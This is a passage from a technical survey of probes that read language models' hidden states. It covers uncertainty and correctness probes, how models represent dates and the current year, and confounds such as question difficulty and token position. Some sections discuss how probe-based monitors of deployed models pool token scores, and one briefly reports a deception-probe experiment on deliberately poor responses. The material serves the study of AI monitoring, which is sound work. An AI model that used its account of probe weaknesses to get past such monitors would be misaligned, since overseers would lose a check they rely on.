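The trivia probe in the theory section mostly read how rare the names in a question were. A probe can exploit a question's topic in a similar way. Suppose half the questions come from a topic with 20% errors and half from one with 60%. A probe that recognises only the topic would be right to rate the second group as riskier. Three quarters of all wrong answers fall in that group but only a third of the right ones, which gives an AUROC of

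0.5 + (0.75 − 0.33)/2 ≈ 0.71

The same probe has an AUROC of 0.5 within either topic, so it performs no better than chance when applied unchanged to a dataset about a single topic.

ProbeDrift's leave-one-out test is prone to this kind of error. Its training data mix nine datasets, and if average AlignScores differ between them, a probe can do well by recognising the dataset, which doesn't help it rank answers within a new one. The results for PubmedQA fit this explanation. The constrained linear model reached a correlation of 0.62 on the mixed data it was fitted to, but only 0.38 when fitted to PubmedQA alone. The mixture was easier to fit, but what the model learned from it was useless on PubmedQA. Subtracting each dataset's average AlignScore before training would remove this shortcut and show how much of the failure it causes.

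A result from Srey and colleagues suggests that uncertainty probes may detect how well known a person is. They trained a probe on 256 claims from short biographies written by Qwen-3-8B. Its AUROC was 0.78 on other claims from the same collection, but 0.65 on a second collection produced by an almost identical request. For Gemma, the figures were 0.74 and 0.56. The two collections had nearly the same subject and format but covered different people, and 33% of Qwen's claims about the first group were correct, compared with 67% for the second. If the first group included both famous and obscure people, the probe could have learned to tell them apart, which would help less among people who are all well known.

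The 0.78 could also be inflated if claims about the same person appeared in both the training and the test data, because the probe could have relied on the person's identity. Labelling is another possible explanation, since the judge checked the first collection against reference texts but labelled the second without them. A direct test of the popularity explanation would be to sort people by how often they are mentioned online and compute AUROC separately for the famous and the obscure.

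Better evidence on difficulty comes from an experiment that ran one model's text through another. Srey and colleagues passed claims generated by Gemma-3-12B through Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from a different developer, and applied a probe to Qwen3-4B's internal variance. This probe's average AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.59 for a probe on Gemma's own internal variance. On text generated by Qwen-3-8B, the probe on Qwen3-4B did about as well as the probe on Qwen-3-8B itself (0.69 against 0.68), and the probe on Gemma did worse, at 0.64.

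These probes seem to detect mainly how plausible or predictable a claim is to language models in general. If they detected something private to the model that wrote the claim, such as a gap in its knowledge, a different model should have been a clearly worse source. Kadavath and colleagues' earlier comparison of two models similarly found that only a small part of P(IK) was specific to the model.

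## Transfer tests of temporal probes

Researchers can train an uncertainty probe on one set of questions and score it on another, because many datasets include answers to check against. Such tests seem to be rarer for probes of time. More often, researchers change the wording of a prompt, the role the model plays or the question it has to answer, then either train a new probe on the hidden states or look only at what the model writes. Training a new probe can show that a signal is still present, but it doesn't test whether the old probe would find it. Researchers who look only at outputs may learn that the model now treats dates differently without learning what has changed inside it.

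### Two current years

Van Adrichem and colleagues measured a model's current year with two tasks that use only its outputs. One task tests which verb tense the model predicts after openings such as "In 1960 there". They define the associative year as the first year at which "is", "are" and "will" together become more likely than "was" and "were". They grouped the present with the future because a sentence that begins "In 2025 there is" can describe either. For years between 1950 and 2050, these five verbs together had more than 90% of the probability on average in every model they tested.

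Across 13 base models (models without instruction training), the associative year differed from the training data's cutoff year by 0.85 years on average. An older method, based on the month whose text a model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years.

The average error of 0.85 years is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 13 cutoffs fall in only two calendar years, 2020 for five models and 2023 for eight. Answering "2023" every time would give an average error of 1.15 years. Better evidence is that the associative years of the two groups don't overlap. They were 2019 or 2020 for all five models with the earlier cutoff, and between 2021 and 2024 for all eight with the later one. The measure also tends to give a year that is too early, which it did for eight models, while it gave one that was too late for only one model.

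Counting tenses in the training text gives much the same result. Van Adrichem and colleagues sampled the data for OLMo 2's two stages of pretraining and counted which tense followed the phrase "In [year] there". The counts gave a current year of 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second, while the 7-billion-parameter model had associative years of 2022 and 2024 after the same stages. The count is in effect a text-only baseline, and it suggests that the associative year may be little more than a record of how writers use tenses.

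To measure the declarative year, they asked the model directly, using ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?", and averaged the answers. Before instruction training, the smaller OLMo 2 model gave an average of 2011, with a spread of 15 years between prompts. Afterwards it answered 2023 to every prompt. To find out why, they repeated the instruction training with every year in the data shifted by a fixed amount, and the stated year shifted too, even when the shift was 200 years. When they instead removed all examples with numbers of 1000 or more, the model answered 2021 to every prompt. Instruction training therefore seems to make the answer consistent, while the years in the training data help determine which year the model gives.

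The associative year persisted under some changes of wording. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a similar switch of tense with six other templates and with twelve sentences in which the verb comes before the year. But the switch disappeared when the prompt named an event instead of a year. After "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", the OLMo 2 models still preferred the past tense, although the event was three years after their cutoff.

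The results for factual knowledge were different again. When asked to complete sentences such as "The most recent Summer Olympics was held in the city of", the base models named the right place or person as of 2023 only 4% of the time, and gave a real but outdated answer 81% of the time. A model can therefore switch tense around 2023 and still name the host or prizewinner of a much earlier year.

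### What one direction responds to

Van Adrichem and colleagues also examined the hidden states of OLMo2-7B, where they ran a true transfer test by learning a direction from one kind of prompt and applying it unchanged to others.

They found the direction with distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS takes two prompts, such as "In 1960, there" and "In 2300, there", and replaces the component along the direction in the first with the component from the second. It adjusts the direction so that the model predicts the tense that fits the inserted year after as many of these swaps as possible. They trained a separate direction for each token and layer on 20,480 pairs with years from 1000 to 4000, and tested it on 1,024 others. Between layers 4 and 22, a single direction at the last token of the year was enough to control the tense.

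They then ran several controls. This table gives the share of successful swaps at four of the layers.

| Layer | Random direction | Words that are not years | Numbers in sums | Prompt in capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 0% | 100% | 74% |
| 10 | 14% | 0% | 88% | 62% |
| 16 | 14% | 46% | 72% | 51% |
| 22 | 14% | 39% | 35% | 39% |

In 14% of the original test pairs, both years call for the same tense, so a swap that does nothing scores 14%. Swapping along a random direction also scored 14%. A second control used DAS on a copy of the model with random weights, where every swap failed. This control is weaker, because the untrained network probably could not produce a suitable verb whatever direction DAS found, which would explain why it scored below 14%.

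The column for sums is the most important for building a probe. Here the replacement came from a number in a sum, such as the 1789 in "999 - 1 + 1789 is". At layer 4, inserting it into a prompt about a year changed the tense every time. Van Adrichem and colleagues describe this as the direction generalising to numbers that look like years. A simpler interpretation is that the direction represents the size of a four-digit number at this depth, and that it appeared to represent years because the training prompts contained only years. A probe along this direction would assign dates to house numbers and prices. The control has only nine sums, and the year-like numbers in them are all below 2023, so it tests only changes towards the past.

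By layer 22 the numbers in sums had lost much of their effect, which could mean that the later direction is more specific to time. But the swaps with capital letters also became less effective, so part of the decline may be because the information had moved to other tokens.

The column for other words is hard to interpret. The replacements came from phrases such as "In summary there", which lead to the present tense, and the researchers inserted them only into prompts that lead to the past. A swap that does nothing would leave the past tense in place and score zero, as it did in many other layers. The best score was 46%, which the researchers point out is below random guessing, but it means that a phrase with no year in it changed the verb almost half the time. In some middle layers, the direction therefore seems to contain part of the decision about tense, not only the year that leads to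 it.

### When the two years come apart

After instruction training, the two years nearly agree, but this is weak evidence that they are connected, since unconnected values can also match. Van Adrichem and colleagues therefore tried to shift the current year.

They fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter model with the system prompt "The current year is 2023", then replaced 2023 with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The stated year matched the new year in 94.6% of cases, while the associative year matched it in 1.7%, or six cases. Even those six matches may be coincidence, because the associative year always fell between 2019 and 2030, a range that includes twelve of the target years.

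Other models don't all show such a sharp split:

| Model | Stated year matches the prompt | Associative year matches |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

In Gemma-3-4B, the associative year followed the prompt more often than the stated year did. Only an exact match counts, so a model that was always one year off would score zero. The two years can differ in several model families, to an extent that depends on the model.

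Edits to the model's weights give more decisive evidence. Van Adrichem and colleagues chose eight target years between 1988 and 2223. Editing what the model gives as the current year moved the stated year to the target all eight times, while the associative year stayed between 2020 and 2023. Editing the links between years and tenses moved the associative year to within six years of every target, while the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. If both answers depended on a single stored value, an edit that moved one should have moved the other.

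A probe validated on one of these years therefore does not measure the other. Suppose a researcher puts different years in the system prompt and trains a probe to predict the year the model will state. On the fine-tuned OLMo model, this probe could be almost perfect on held-out prompts. But the probe would often be wrong if a monitor used it to predict whether the model would write about 2030 as past or future, because the prompt hardly changes the tense. Testing the probe on the unmodified model would not reveal this, since both years are about 2023 in that model.

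The model's choice of tense and the year it states also seem to depend on different parts of the network. When van Adrichem and colleagues switched off a few layers at a time, the tense depended mainly on the tokens of the year, and on the last token in later layers. The tokens and layers that mattered for the stated year changed with the phrasing of the prompt, for example between "What is the current year?" and "Date today:". A probe placed using one phrasing might therefore work poorly with another.

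### Playing a role

In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested how stable a date signal is when a model plays a historical figure, since the role does not change when events happened. They took 100 people who died between 1890 and 1993, told the model, for example, "You are Marilyn Monroe", and asked questions such as which year was the first of a certain US president's term. They trained ridge regressions on the hidden states to predict the year, with and without a role, and scored them on questions and characters absent from the training data.

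| Model | Role | Rank correlation | Error (RMSE, years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 0.996 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | historical figure | 0.974 | 10.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | none | 0.998 | 2.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | historical figure | 0.994 | 5.4 |

The rank correlation measures whether the probe puts the years in the right order, and the root-mean-square error (RMSE) measures how far off its predictions typically are. The order is nearly intact in the role-play prompts, but the error is two to four times as large. Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that a role adds an offset, shifting all the predicted years by the same amount.

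An offset is possible, but these figures are not good evidence for one. Bai and colleagues appear to have trained a separate probe for each setting. If a role added the same vector c to every hidden state, the probe's prediction would be

w·(h + c) + b = w·h + (w·c + b)

and training would only have to choose a different constant b. The error would not increase at all. An offset could raise the error of a retrained probe only if it varied from role to role or from question to question. For Llama it would have to vary by about √(10.8² − 2.6²), or 10.5 years.

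Ordinary noise explains the high correlation equally well. If the questions cover every president since 1789, the correct years have a standard deviation of about 68 years. Random errors of 10.8 years would then leave a correlation of

√(1 − (10.8/68)²) ≈ 0.99

so a probe can put two centuries of presidents in nearly the right order even when most of its dates are several years off.

To test for an offset, one would train the probe without a role and apply it unchanged to the role-play prompts. The squared error then splits into two parts:

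RMSE² = (average error)² + (spread of the errors)²

An offset would appear in the first part and noise in the second. Computing the average error for each character would also show whether the dates drift towards that character's lifetime. The distinction matters because a known offset is easy to subtract, while an unknown one would push scores across any fixed cut-off.

A second experiment used the release dates of works from 1950 to 2020. The probe's error rose only slightly when the models were given a role, from 7.3 to 7.7 years for Llama and from 8.2 to 8.9 for Gemma. However, Llama's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about whether a work had come out in a given year fell from 85.0% to 38.6%. Bai and colleagues attribute this fall to the shift in the date signal, but an extra 0.4 years of error seems far too small to explain it. An accuracy of 38.6% is also below chance if half the correct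 answers are yes. Llama had probably started to answer differently, perhaps in character, while its date signal had hardly changed.

The third version of the prompt told the model the year its character died and instructed it not to know about anything later. The probe's error on release dates then rose to 8.2 years for Llama and 9.3 for Gemma. These changes are also small, but they go in the same direction as before, so the role probably disturbs the date signal somewhat.

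Bai and colleagues also argue that the model has only a relative sense of time. Without a role, the rank correlation for release dates was 0.87 over the whole period, but it never exceeded 0.31 within any span of five years. However, correlations always fall when the range is narrow. Five consecutive years have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.4 years, so a probe with random errors of 7.3 years should reach a correlation of about

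√2 / √(2 + 7.3²) ≈ 0.19

The average over the fourteen spans in their results is 0.18. The low correlations therefore need no special explanation, and they reflect the same imprecision in the probe that the RMSE already shows.

Bai and colleagues trained other probes to detect whether a person is alive or dead. On Llama, the probes were nearly 100% accurate after "Tell me something about" and a name, but about 85% accurate after "You are" and the name. The prompts differ in more than the role, since the first asks for facts about the person. But the model's answers showed a similar gap. When asked directly whether the person was alive or dead, Llama was right every time without a role and 88.9% of the time with one.

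A more detailed test put a year in the prompt and used the probe to predict whether the person was still alive that year. The probe was less accurate for years closer to the death, with or without a role. Bai and colleagues conclude that the model lacks a precise record of when people died. But each of these probes had only about 370 training examples for the 4,096 numbers in Llama's hidden state, so the probes themselves may also have been imprecise.

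### Compressed distances

A straight-line probe assumes that equal steps in time correspond to equal steps along some direction. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, report that models compress distant years. Their main evidence comes from outputs. They asked 12 models to rate how similar two years are, on a scale from 0 to 1, for every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. They then tried to predict the ratings with three measures of distance. One was the difference between the logarithms of the two numbers. Another counted how many digits have to change. The third treats 2025 as the present, and for two years i and j on the same side of it the distance is

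d = | log(|2025 − i|) − log(|2025 − j|) |

With natural logarithms, 2005 and 2015 are 0.69 apart on this measure, while 1525 and 1535 are only 0.02 apart. For years on opposite sides of 2025, the measure adds the two logarithms instead of subtracting them.

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models adopt a reference point near the present and compress years more the further they are from it. The evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues set the reference point at 2025 themselves, and the resulting measure fitted the ratings best in six of the 12 models, often by a small margin. In Llama-3.1-70B it explained 58% of the variation in ratings, compared with 49% for ordinary logarithms and 44% for the number of changed digits. The spelling of the years therefore explains a good deal, and a model may rate 1899 as similar to 1999 because three of the four digits match. In GPT-4o, the 2025 measure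 was also the best predictor when the prompt asked about "numbers" instead of "years", although numbers have no present. When Li and colleagues instead estimated the reference point from the ratings, the clearest results ranged from 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B to 2024 for GPT-4o.

They also trained linear probes on the hidden states of ten open models to predict each of the three distances. In the Qwen2.5 models, ordinary logarithmic distance was easiest to read in early layers, and distance relative to 2025 in later ones. They describe this as the model building a sense of time out of plain numbers. The order fits van Adrichem and colleagues' finding that numbers in sums also had the most effect in early layers. The late-layer result is harder to interpret because the probes read the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes its rating. If the ratings follow the 2025 measure, a probe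 that detects the upcoming rating will appear to detect a representation of time.

Compression matters most when a probe has to work outside its training range. Suppose that a single direction encodes each year y as s = log(2025 − y), without noise, and that a linear probe gives exact dates for 2005 and 2015. A difference of 0.69 in s then counts as ten years. The value of s for 1525 is 3.91 larger than for 2015, which the probe converts into 56 years, so it dates 1525 to 1959. The probe still puts all years up to the present in the right order, so its rank correlation is perfect even though its date for 1525 is wrong by more than 400 years.

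A real probe can combine many directions and partly straighten such a curve. Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes dated historical figures well, so linear probes can work despite compression in ratings. But the compression makes a probe's accuracy on recent years a poor guide to its accuracy on distant ones.

### Circles and clusters

Some quantities repeat, and for these no single direction is enough. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, developed a way to compare possible shapes in the hidden states. The researcher first states how far apart any two labels should be if the shape is right. For days of the year on a circle, with each date written as a fraction of the year and δ the difference between two dates, the distance is

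d = 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ))

This is the straight-line distance between two points on a circle of radius 1. It makes 31 December and 1 January neighbours and puts 1 January and 1 July at opposite ends. The method then looks for a linear projection W of the hidden states, usually into three dimensions, whose distances match d as closely as possible. On held-out examples, the mismatch is

S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

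and the shape with the lowest S wins.

Tiblias and colleagues applied this to eight open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, using prompts that gave dates or times for three people and ended in a question about them. Days of the year fitted a circle best in nearly every model. Historical events between 1900 and 2000 mostly fitted a semicircle, and intervals such as "every day" or "every six years" fitted a line with logarithmic spacing. Tiblias and colleagues warn that the logarithmic spacing could be an artefact, because they spaced their labels that way. Several shapes often fitted almost equally well, and the method tests only the shapes that researchers specify.

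The cost of reading a circle with a straight line can be worked out exactly. Let t be the date as a fraction of the year, and suppose that the hidden state contains cos 2πt and sin 2πt with no noise at all. The date is fully determined. If all dates are equally common, the best straight-line prediction of t is

t̂ = 0.5 − (1/π) sin 2πt

and its R² is 6/π², or about 0.61. The typical error is 66 days. For 1 January and 31 December the sine is zero or close to it, so the probe places both in early July. A researcher might conclude from the R² of 0.61 that the model knows dates only roughly, when the whole error comes from the shape of the probe. Training one linear probe for the cosine and one for the sine, then converting the two outputs into an angle, recovers every date exactly.

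The same mistake can stay hidden until the data change. If the training dates all fall between April and September, they cover half the circle, and a straight line fits half a circle very well. The best prediction becomes

t̂ = 0.5 − (2/π²) sin 2πt

with an R² of 0.99 on new dates from the same months. But the probe dates 25 November to the middle of August and New Year's Day to early July. There is no confound here, and the signal itself is the same in winter as in summer. A held-out test on summer dates would have given no warning.

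The figure of 0.99 also applies to the semicircle that Tiblias and colleagues found for historical events. A linear probe can therefore get a high R² on a curved signal, as long as the curve doesn't form a closed loop.

The shape also depended on the question in the prompt. At the date itself, the hidden states formed a circle. When the prompt ended with "The oldest is", the hidden states at the last token also formed a circle. When the same text ended with "The only one born in summer is", they formed separate clusters, one for each season. There is little reason to expect a date probe trained at the last token of the first prompt to work on the second, where the model may have reduced the date to a season. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' probes for training order still worked when the input changed from the fine-tuning text to new questions, but all of those questions were about what a name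 meant.

A clear circle does not imply that the model can use it. Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B had almost equally good circles for dates, but Llama-3.2-3B answered 81% of the questions correctly and Llama-3.1-8B answered 39%. Guessing among three names would give 33%. Qwen2.5-3B had one of the clearest circles and got 36% right.

Tiblias and colleagues also tested whether Llama-3.2-3B uses its circle. They added noise to the first-layer hidden state at the date. Noise in a two-dimensional subspace found by their method lowered accuracy, while noise in a random subspace of the same dimension had no visible effect. But a first-layer hidden state holds little more than the identity of its own token, so the noise may simply have made it hard for the model to tell which month the prompt named.

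### Dates attached to facts

A date in a prompt often serves to select the right fact. In *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025) tested how well models use such dates, looking only at outputs. Their dataset, TimeStress, has 2,003 facts that were true for a limited period, such as Barack Obama being president of the United States. For each fact, they wrote a question with its answer and put different dates in front, such as "In 2011, who was the president of the USA? Barack Obama" and the same text with 1998. A model passes a comparison if it gives the answer a higher probability with the correct date than with the wrong one. Since the answer is the same both times, a model can't pass just because a name is famous.

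Of the 18 models tested, the best five passed between 72% and 83% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. A stricter score is the share of facts on which a model passes every comparison. The instruction-trained version of Gemma-2-27B had the highest, at 6%, and most other models scored 2% or less.

The 6% exaggerates how often a date misleads the model, and the 72% to 83% gives a better idea. An average fact has 11 correct and 74 wrong dates, divided among years, months and exact days. If Ammar Khodja and colleagues compared every correct date with every wrong one of the same precision, they made roughly 270 comparisons for such a fact. A model with an independent 99% chance of passing each comparison would pass all of them for only about 7% of facts.

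Ammar Khodja and colleagues also found that the average probability of the answer was highest for dates within the period when the fact was true, and declined gradually on both sides. In years when the fact started or stopped being true, it was still well above the level for wrong dates. They suggest that training texts mention a fact together with those years especially often, as with the first year of a presidency. This pattern looks more like a loose association between a fact and nearby years than a check of whether the date falls inside a period. Bai and colleagues saw something similar when they asked role-playing models about years around the character's death. Llama and Claude refused more often after the death, but the refusals increased gradually instead of starting in that year.

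Gemma-2-27B passed every comparison for about 10% of facts when the dates were plain years, but for 6% when months and exact days also counted. A fact is less likely to pass every comparison when there are more of them, so the drop is weak evidence that the model handles exact dates worse.

Because these tests don't examine hidden states, they can't show whether a model no longer represents the date or represents it but doesn't use it to recall the fact. A date probe on the same prompts could help separate the two cases. If the probe correctly decoded 1998 on prompts where the model still ranked Obama higher for that year, the date would have been available at that point and the failure would be in the recall.

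## Long responses, long contexts and probes in deployment

Most of the date probes described so far read a single position in a short prompt. A monitor for a deployed model must handle answers of hundreds of tokens and prompts of up to a million. It will read positions the probe was not trained on, where the same direction may mean something else. Rios-Sialer and colleagues' time-horizon direction, for example, means different things at different points in a prompt. The monitor must also combine many scores into one decision.

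### Turning many scores into one

Suppose a probe scores every token of an answer, and a score above zero signals an error. The model writes five tokens, the third of which is a wrong name, and the scores are −2, −2, 3, −2 and −2. The monitor could use the last token's score, the mean or the maximum. It could also use attention pooling, a weighted average whose weights depend on the hidden states. A real attention probe learns its weights from data, but to keep the example short, let a token with score s have the weight exp(s). The pooled score is then

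Σ s·exp(s) / Σ exp(s)

The table gives each rule's result for the five tokens, and again after the model adds 1,000 correct tokens that each score −2.

| Pooling rule | 5 tokens | 1,005 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Mean | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Maximum | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Attention | 2.9 | −1.4 |

The mean misses the error even in the short answer. Attention pooling catches it there but misses it in the long answer, where the wrong name has a weight of 20 but the 1,004 correct tokens, at 0.14 each, have a combined weight of 136. The last token misses the error in both answers, although in a real model its hidden state can contain information from earlier tokens.

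Only the maximum still works at 1,005 tokens, but it produces more false alarms as responses get longer. Real scores vary, so suppose that the scores of correct tokens are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. About 2.3% of them are then above zero. A monitor that flags any answer whose maximum score is above zero would flag 11% of correct five-token answers and practically every correct answer of 1,000 tokens. A higher threshold chosen to fix this for one length would be wrong for another.

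A compromise is to average over short windows and take the highest average. With windows of ten tokens, the standard deviation of an average falls to 0.32, so a correct window would have to be 6.3 standard deviations above its mean to raise a false alarm. But the monitor misses a single wrong name among nine correct tokens, because the average is only −1.5, so the window has to be about as long as whatever the probe is meant to find.

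These rules can also change the outcome of an experiment. In Stacey and colleagues' transfer tests, the mean over an answer transferred better than its last token. A single researcher's small experiment on a deception probe gave a more striking result. The researcher trained probes on 287 role-play responses and tested them on 912 multiple-choice responses, some of them deliberately poor. The test compared the original responses with a one-sentence template that stated the same choice. The researcher selected the second pooling rule using other models and fixed the analysis before running it on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The figures are AUROC.

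| Pooling rule | Original response | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over the whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Mean over the last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The template appears to help the probe under the first pooling rule but hurt it under the second. The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. The cause of this difference is less clear, because each pooling rule had its own probe, so the comparison changes both. The template also removed the reasoning that a response's label was based on. Three of the four scores are below chance, so the experiment gives no reason to use either rule.

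### Uncertainty during step-by-step reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *What is temporal awareness?* claims that a model's internal uncertainty shows most strongly at the first step of this reasoning and then fades, but the page gives no model, method or figures. "Fades" could also mean two things. The probe's average score might fall because reasoning makes the model more confident, as intended. Or the score might become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which would be a problem for a monitor.

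*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) reports the published result closest to the claim. The study gave two 8-billion-parameter models 1,500 competition maths problems, half easy and half hard. At ten points between the 4th and the 512th token of the reasoning, it averaged the last four hidden states and trained a linear probe to predict whether the final answer would be right. AUROC was already 0.84 after four tokens, stayed around 0.8 for about 100 tokens and then declined. The paper concludes that the model assesses its own chance of success almost immediately.

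An AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens is impressive only if the question alone could not have given it. Qwen3-8B, one of the two models, solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. It follows that 73% of its right answers were to easy problems, but only 18% of its wrong ones. A predictor that knew only which half a problem came from would therefore have an AUROC of

0.5 + (0.73 − 0.18)/2 ≈ 0.77

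David's baselines used the length of the reasoning so far and the entropy of the next token, neither of which contains much information about the question. Within the two halves, his probe's AUROC after four tokens was 0.77 and 0.72. Problems within each half also differ in difficulty, so these figures don't separate information about the model's own attempt from information about how hard the problem is.

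Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, ran the missing control. If a dataset has several attempts at each problem, the AUROC splits into two parts:

AUROC = λ · AUROC(same problem) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(different problems)

Here λ is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which both answers are to the same problem. A probe that detects only difficulty gives every attempt at a problem the same score, so its AUROC on pairs from the same problem is exactly 0.5. With one attempt per problem, as in David's study, λ is zero and the total includes no comparisons between attempts at the same problem.

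Bulut used public data with 256 attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, at each of 128 maths problems. He repeated David's method as closely as he could and got nearly the same result, an AUROC of 0.849 after four tokens. He then compared attempts at the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough right and wrong answers. In this comparison, the probe's AUROC was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527), and it was no better than chance at any of the ten points up to token 512. Scoring each attempt by how often the model's other attempts at that problem succeeded gave an AUROC of 0.981.

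The overall AUROC also fell, much as the temporal-awareness project describes, from 0.849 at token 4 to 0.586 at token 16, and it stayed near 0.55 from token 32 onwards. The set of responses was the same up to token 128, so the fall did not come from easy problems finishing first. Bulut interprets it as information about the problem disappearing from the latest hidden states as the model moves on to other text. The model could still attend to the prompt. The probe had never detected the model's uncertainty about its attempt, so that was not the signal that faded in this experiment.

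The fall is much steeper than in David's study, perhaps because Bulut's probe had only 128 different problems to learn difficulty from. His experiment also covers only maths and one model in compressed form, and like David's it reads only the final layer. It doesn't rule out a signal specific to the attempt. When Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state and trained a new probe, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.556 at token 32. In three of the 22 problems, a probe could separate successful and failed attempts from the first tokens. In two of those three, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered with hardly any reasoning.

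Other studies found that predictions stay level or improve. Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, predicted success on three sets of maths problems, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so that guessing would give 50%. This is their probe's accuracy in percent:

| Model and dataset | Before the first token | Halfway | Complete response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AQuA | 60.0 | 60.1 | 69.4 |
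| Llama-3.1-8B, Olympiad | 76.4 | 76.5 | 75.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Cn-k12 | 69.1 | 67.2 | 70.9 |
| Mistral-7B, AQuA | 64.7 | 65.1 | 80.2 |
| Mistral-7B, Olympiad | 71.8 | 74.2 | 75.9 |
| Mistral-7B, Cn-k12 | 67.1 | 67.8 | 71.4 |

Afzal and colleagues included a text-only baseline, a BERT classifier that took the question and the response so far as input. Its accuracy before the first token was between 53.5% and 69.1%, so most of what the probe predicted on the Olympiad problems was available from the wording of the question. The large jump in accuracy at the end on AQuA with Mistral may be due to the researchers' limit of 512 tokens per response, because a classifier given the end of a response can detect whether the model reached an answer. BERT's accuracy on this dataset also rose, from 60.1% to 71.8%. David used the same limit, so his probe may partly have predicted which responses would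 be cut off.

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then try again. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) divided each chain of thought into shorter chunks that end in an intermediate answer, then predicted from earlier points in the chunk whether that answer would be right. With R1-Distill-Llama-8B, accuracy rose from about 65% a tenth of the way through to 69% halfway and 74% just before the end, with a peak of 79%. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the model's confidence in its own tokens. On three benchmarks, confidence in 64-token windows near the end of the reasoning best separated right answers from wrong ones.

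We would expect a late rise if the probe partly checks the answer, because the answer usually doesn't exist at the start. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers interrupted Qwen2.5-3B after each step of a school maths problem and asked for its answer. The model was right 1.5% of the time before the first step, 27% after the third and 56% after the complete chain. A probe that predicts success at the first token is therefore probably measuring how hard the problem looks. The project's claim may hold for its own unnamed model, but the published evidence doesn't support it as a general rule.

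### What changes from one step to the next

When a probe's score changes over the course of an answer, the model's uncertainty may have changed. Researchers can measure this without a probe by cutting the reasoning at some point, letting the model continue several times and counting how often it succeeds. Bulut did this with two small models on 89 problems, limiting each continuation to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. Such a limit can distort the measure. Less work remains late in a chain of thought, so the model may finish within the limit without any new insight. When the limit rose to 4,096 tokens, one model could solve some problems from the first 16 tokens of reasoning, although it had seemed to work them out only midway under the lower limit. Of the 178 combinations of problem and model, only one met his criteria for a partial solution that helped more than a fresh start with the same total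 number of tokens.

A probe trained at one step may also work poorly at later steps, just as one trained on questions can fail on summaries. That can't explain the decline in David's results, because he trained a new probe at every point.

A third possibility is that the set of responses has changed. Only 566 of David's 1,500 responses were still running at token 512, most of them to hard problems, and he attributes the decline in his probe's accuracy to this. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, wrote longer responses to problems that people find harder, and succeeded less often when its responses were long. A probe that only counted tokens would therefore predict some failures.

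Measuring position as a percentage of the finished response, as Afzal and colleagues did, keeps every response in the sample at every measured position. But the halfway point can be token 50 in one response and token 250 in another, and the final length isn't available to a live monitor. Holding one factor constant can also introduce another confounding factor. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports how often an error in a chain of thought carries through to the answer. The rate was 33.5% for errors at an early step, 27.4% in the middle and 22.5% at a late one, which might suggest that models become more settled as they go on. Among errors with three or four steps still to come, the corresponding rates were 29.4%, 23.1% and 30.6%. Late errors with that many steps left came mostly from one difficult benchmark, which raised the last figure.

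A fair test of whether uncertainty fades would follow the same responses through every step, train a new probe at each step, and compare only attempts at the same problem. Bulut's experiment comes closest to this, but it found almost no uncertainty signal that could fade.

### Progress and remaining length

A probe might also estimate how far the model has got through a response, or how much it still has to write. Position is the obvious confound. Suppose that responses average 400 tokens with a standard deviation of 100, and that a researcher samples one token at random from each. The correlation between a token's position and the number of tokens still to come is −0.7, so a probe that tracked only token position would predict the remaining length with an R² of 0.49, even with no information about any plan.

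In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow instructions about length, such as a request for 500 words. Their method rewards the model for hitting the target and also trains it to state how many words it has written. To see what had changed inside Qwen2.5-7B, they used probes to predict the length of each response from the hidden states at its first and last tokens. The probe at the last token did well from layer 2 onwards, while the probe at the first token predicted almost nothing in the early layers and began to work around layer 10. They describe the last-token result as awareness of length and the first-token result as planning.

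At the last token, however, the length of the response is the token's position minus the length of the prompt. A model can compute position with a simple mechanism. If an attention head spreads its weight evenly over n tokens, the first token gets 1/n of the weight, which determines n. A probe that can read the length at layer 2 may therefore show only that the model tracks position, which it must do to write at all.

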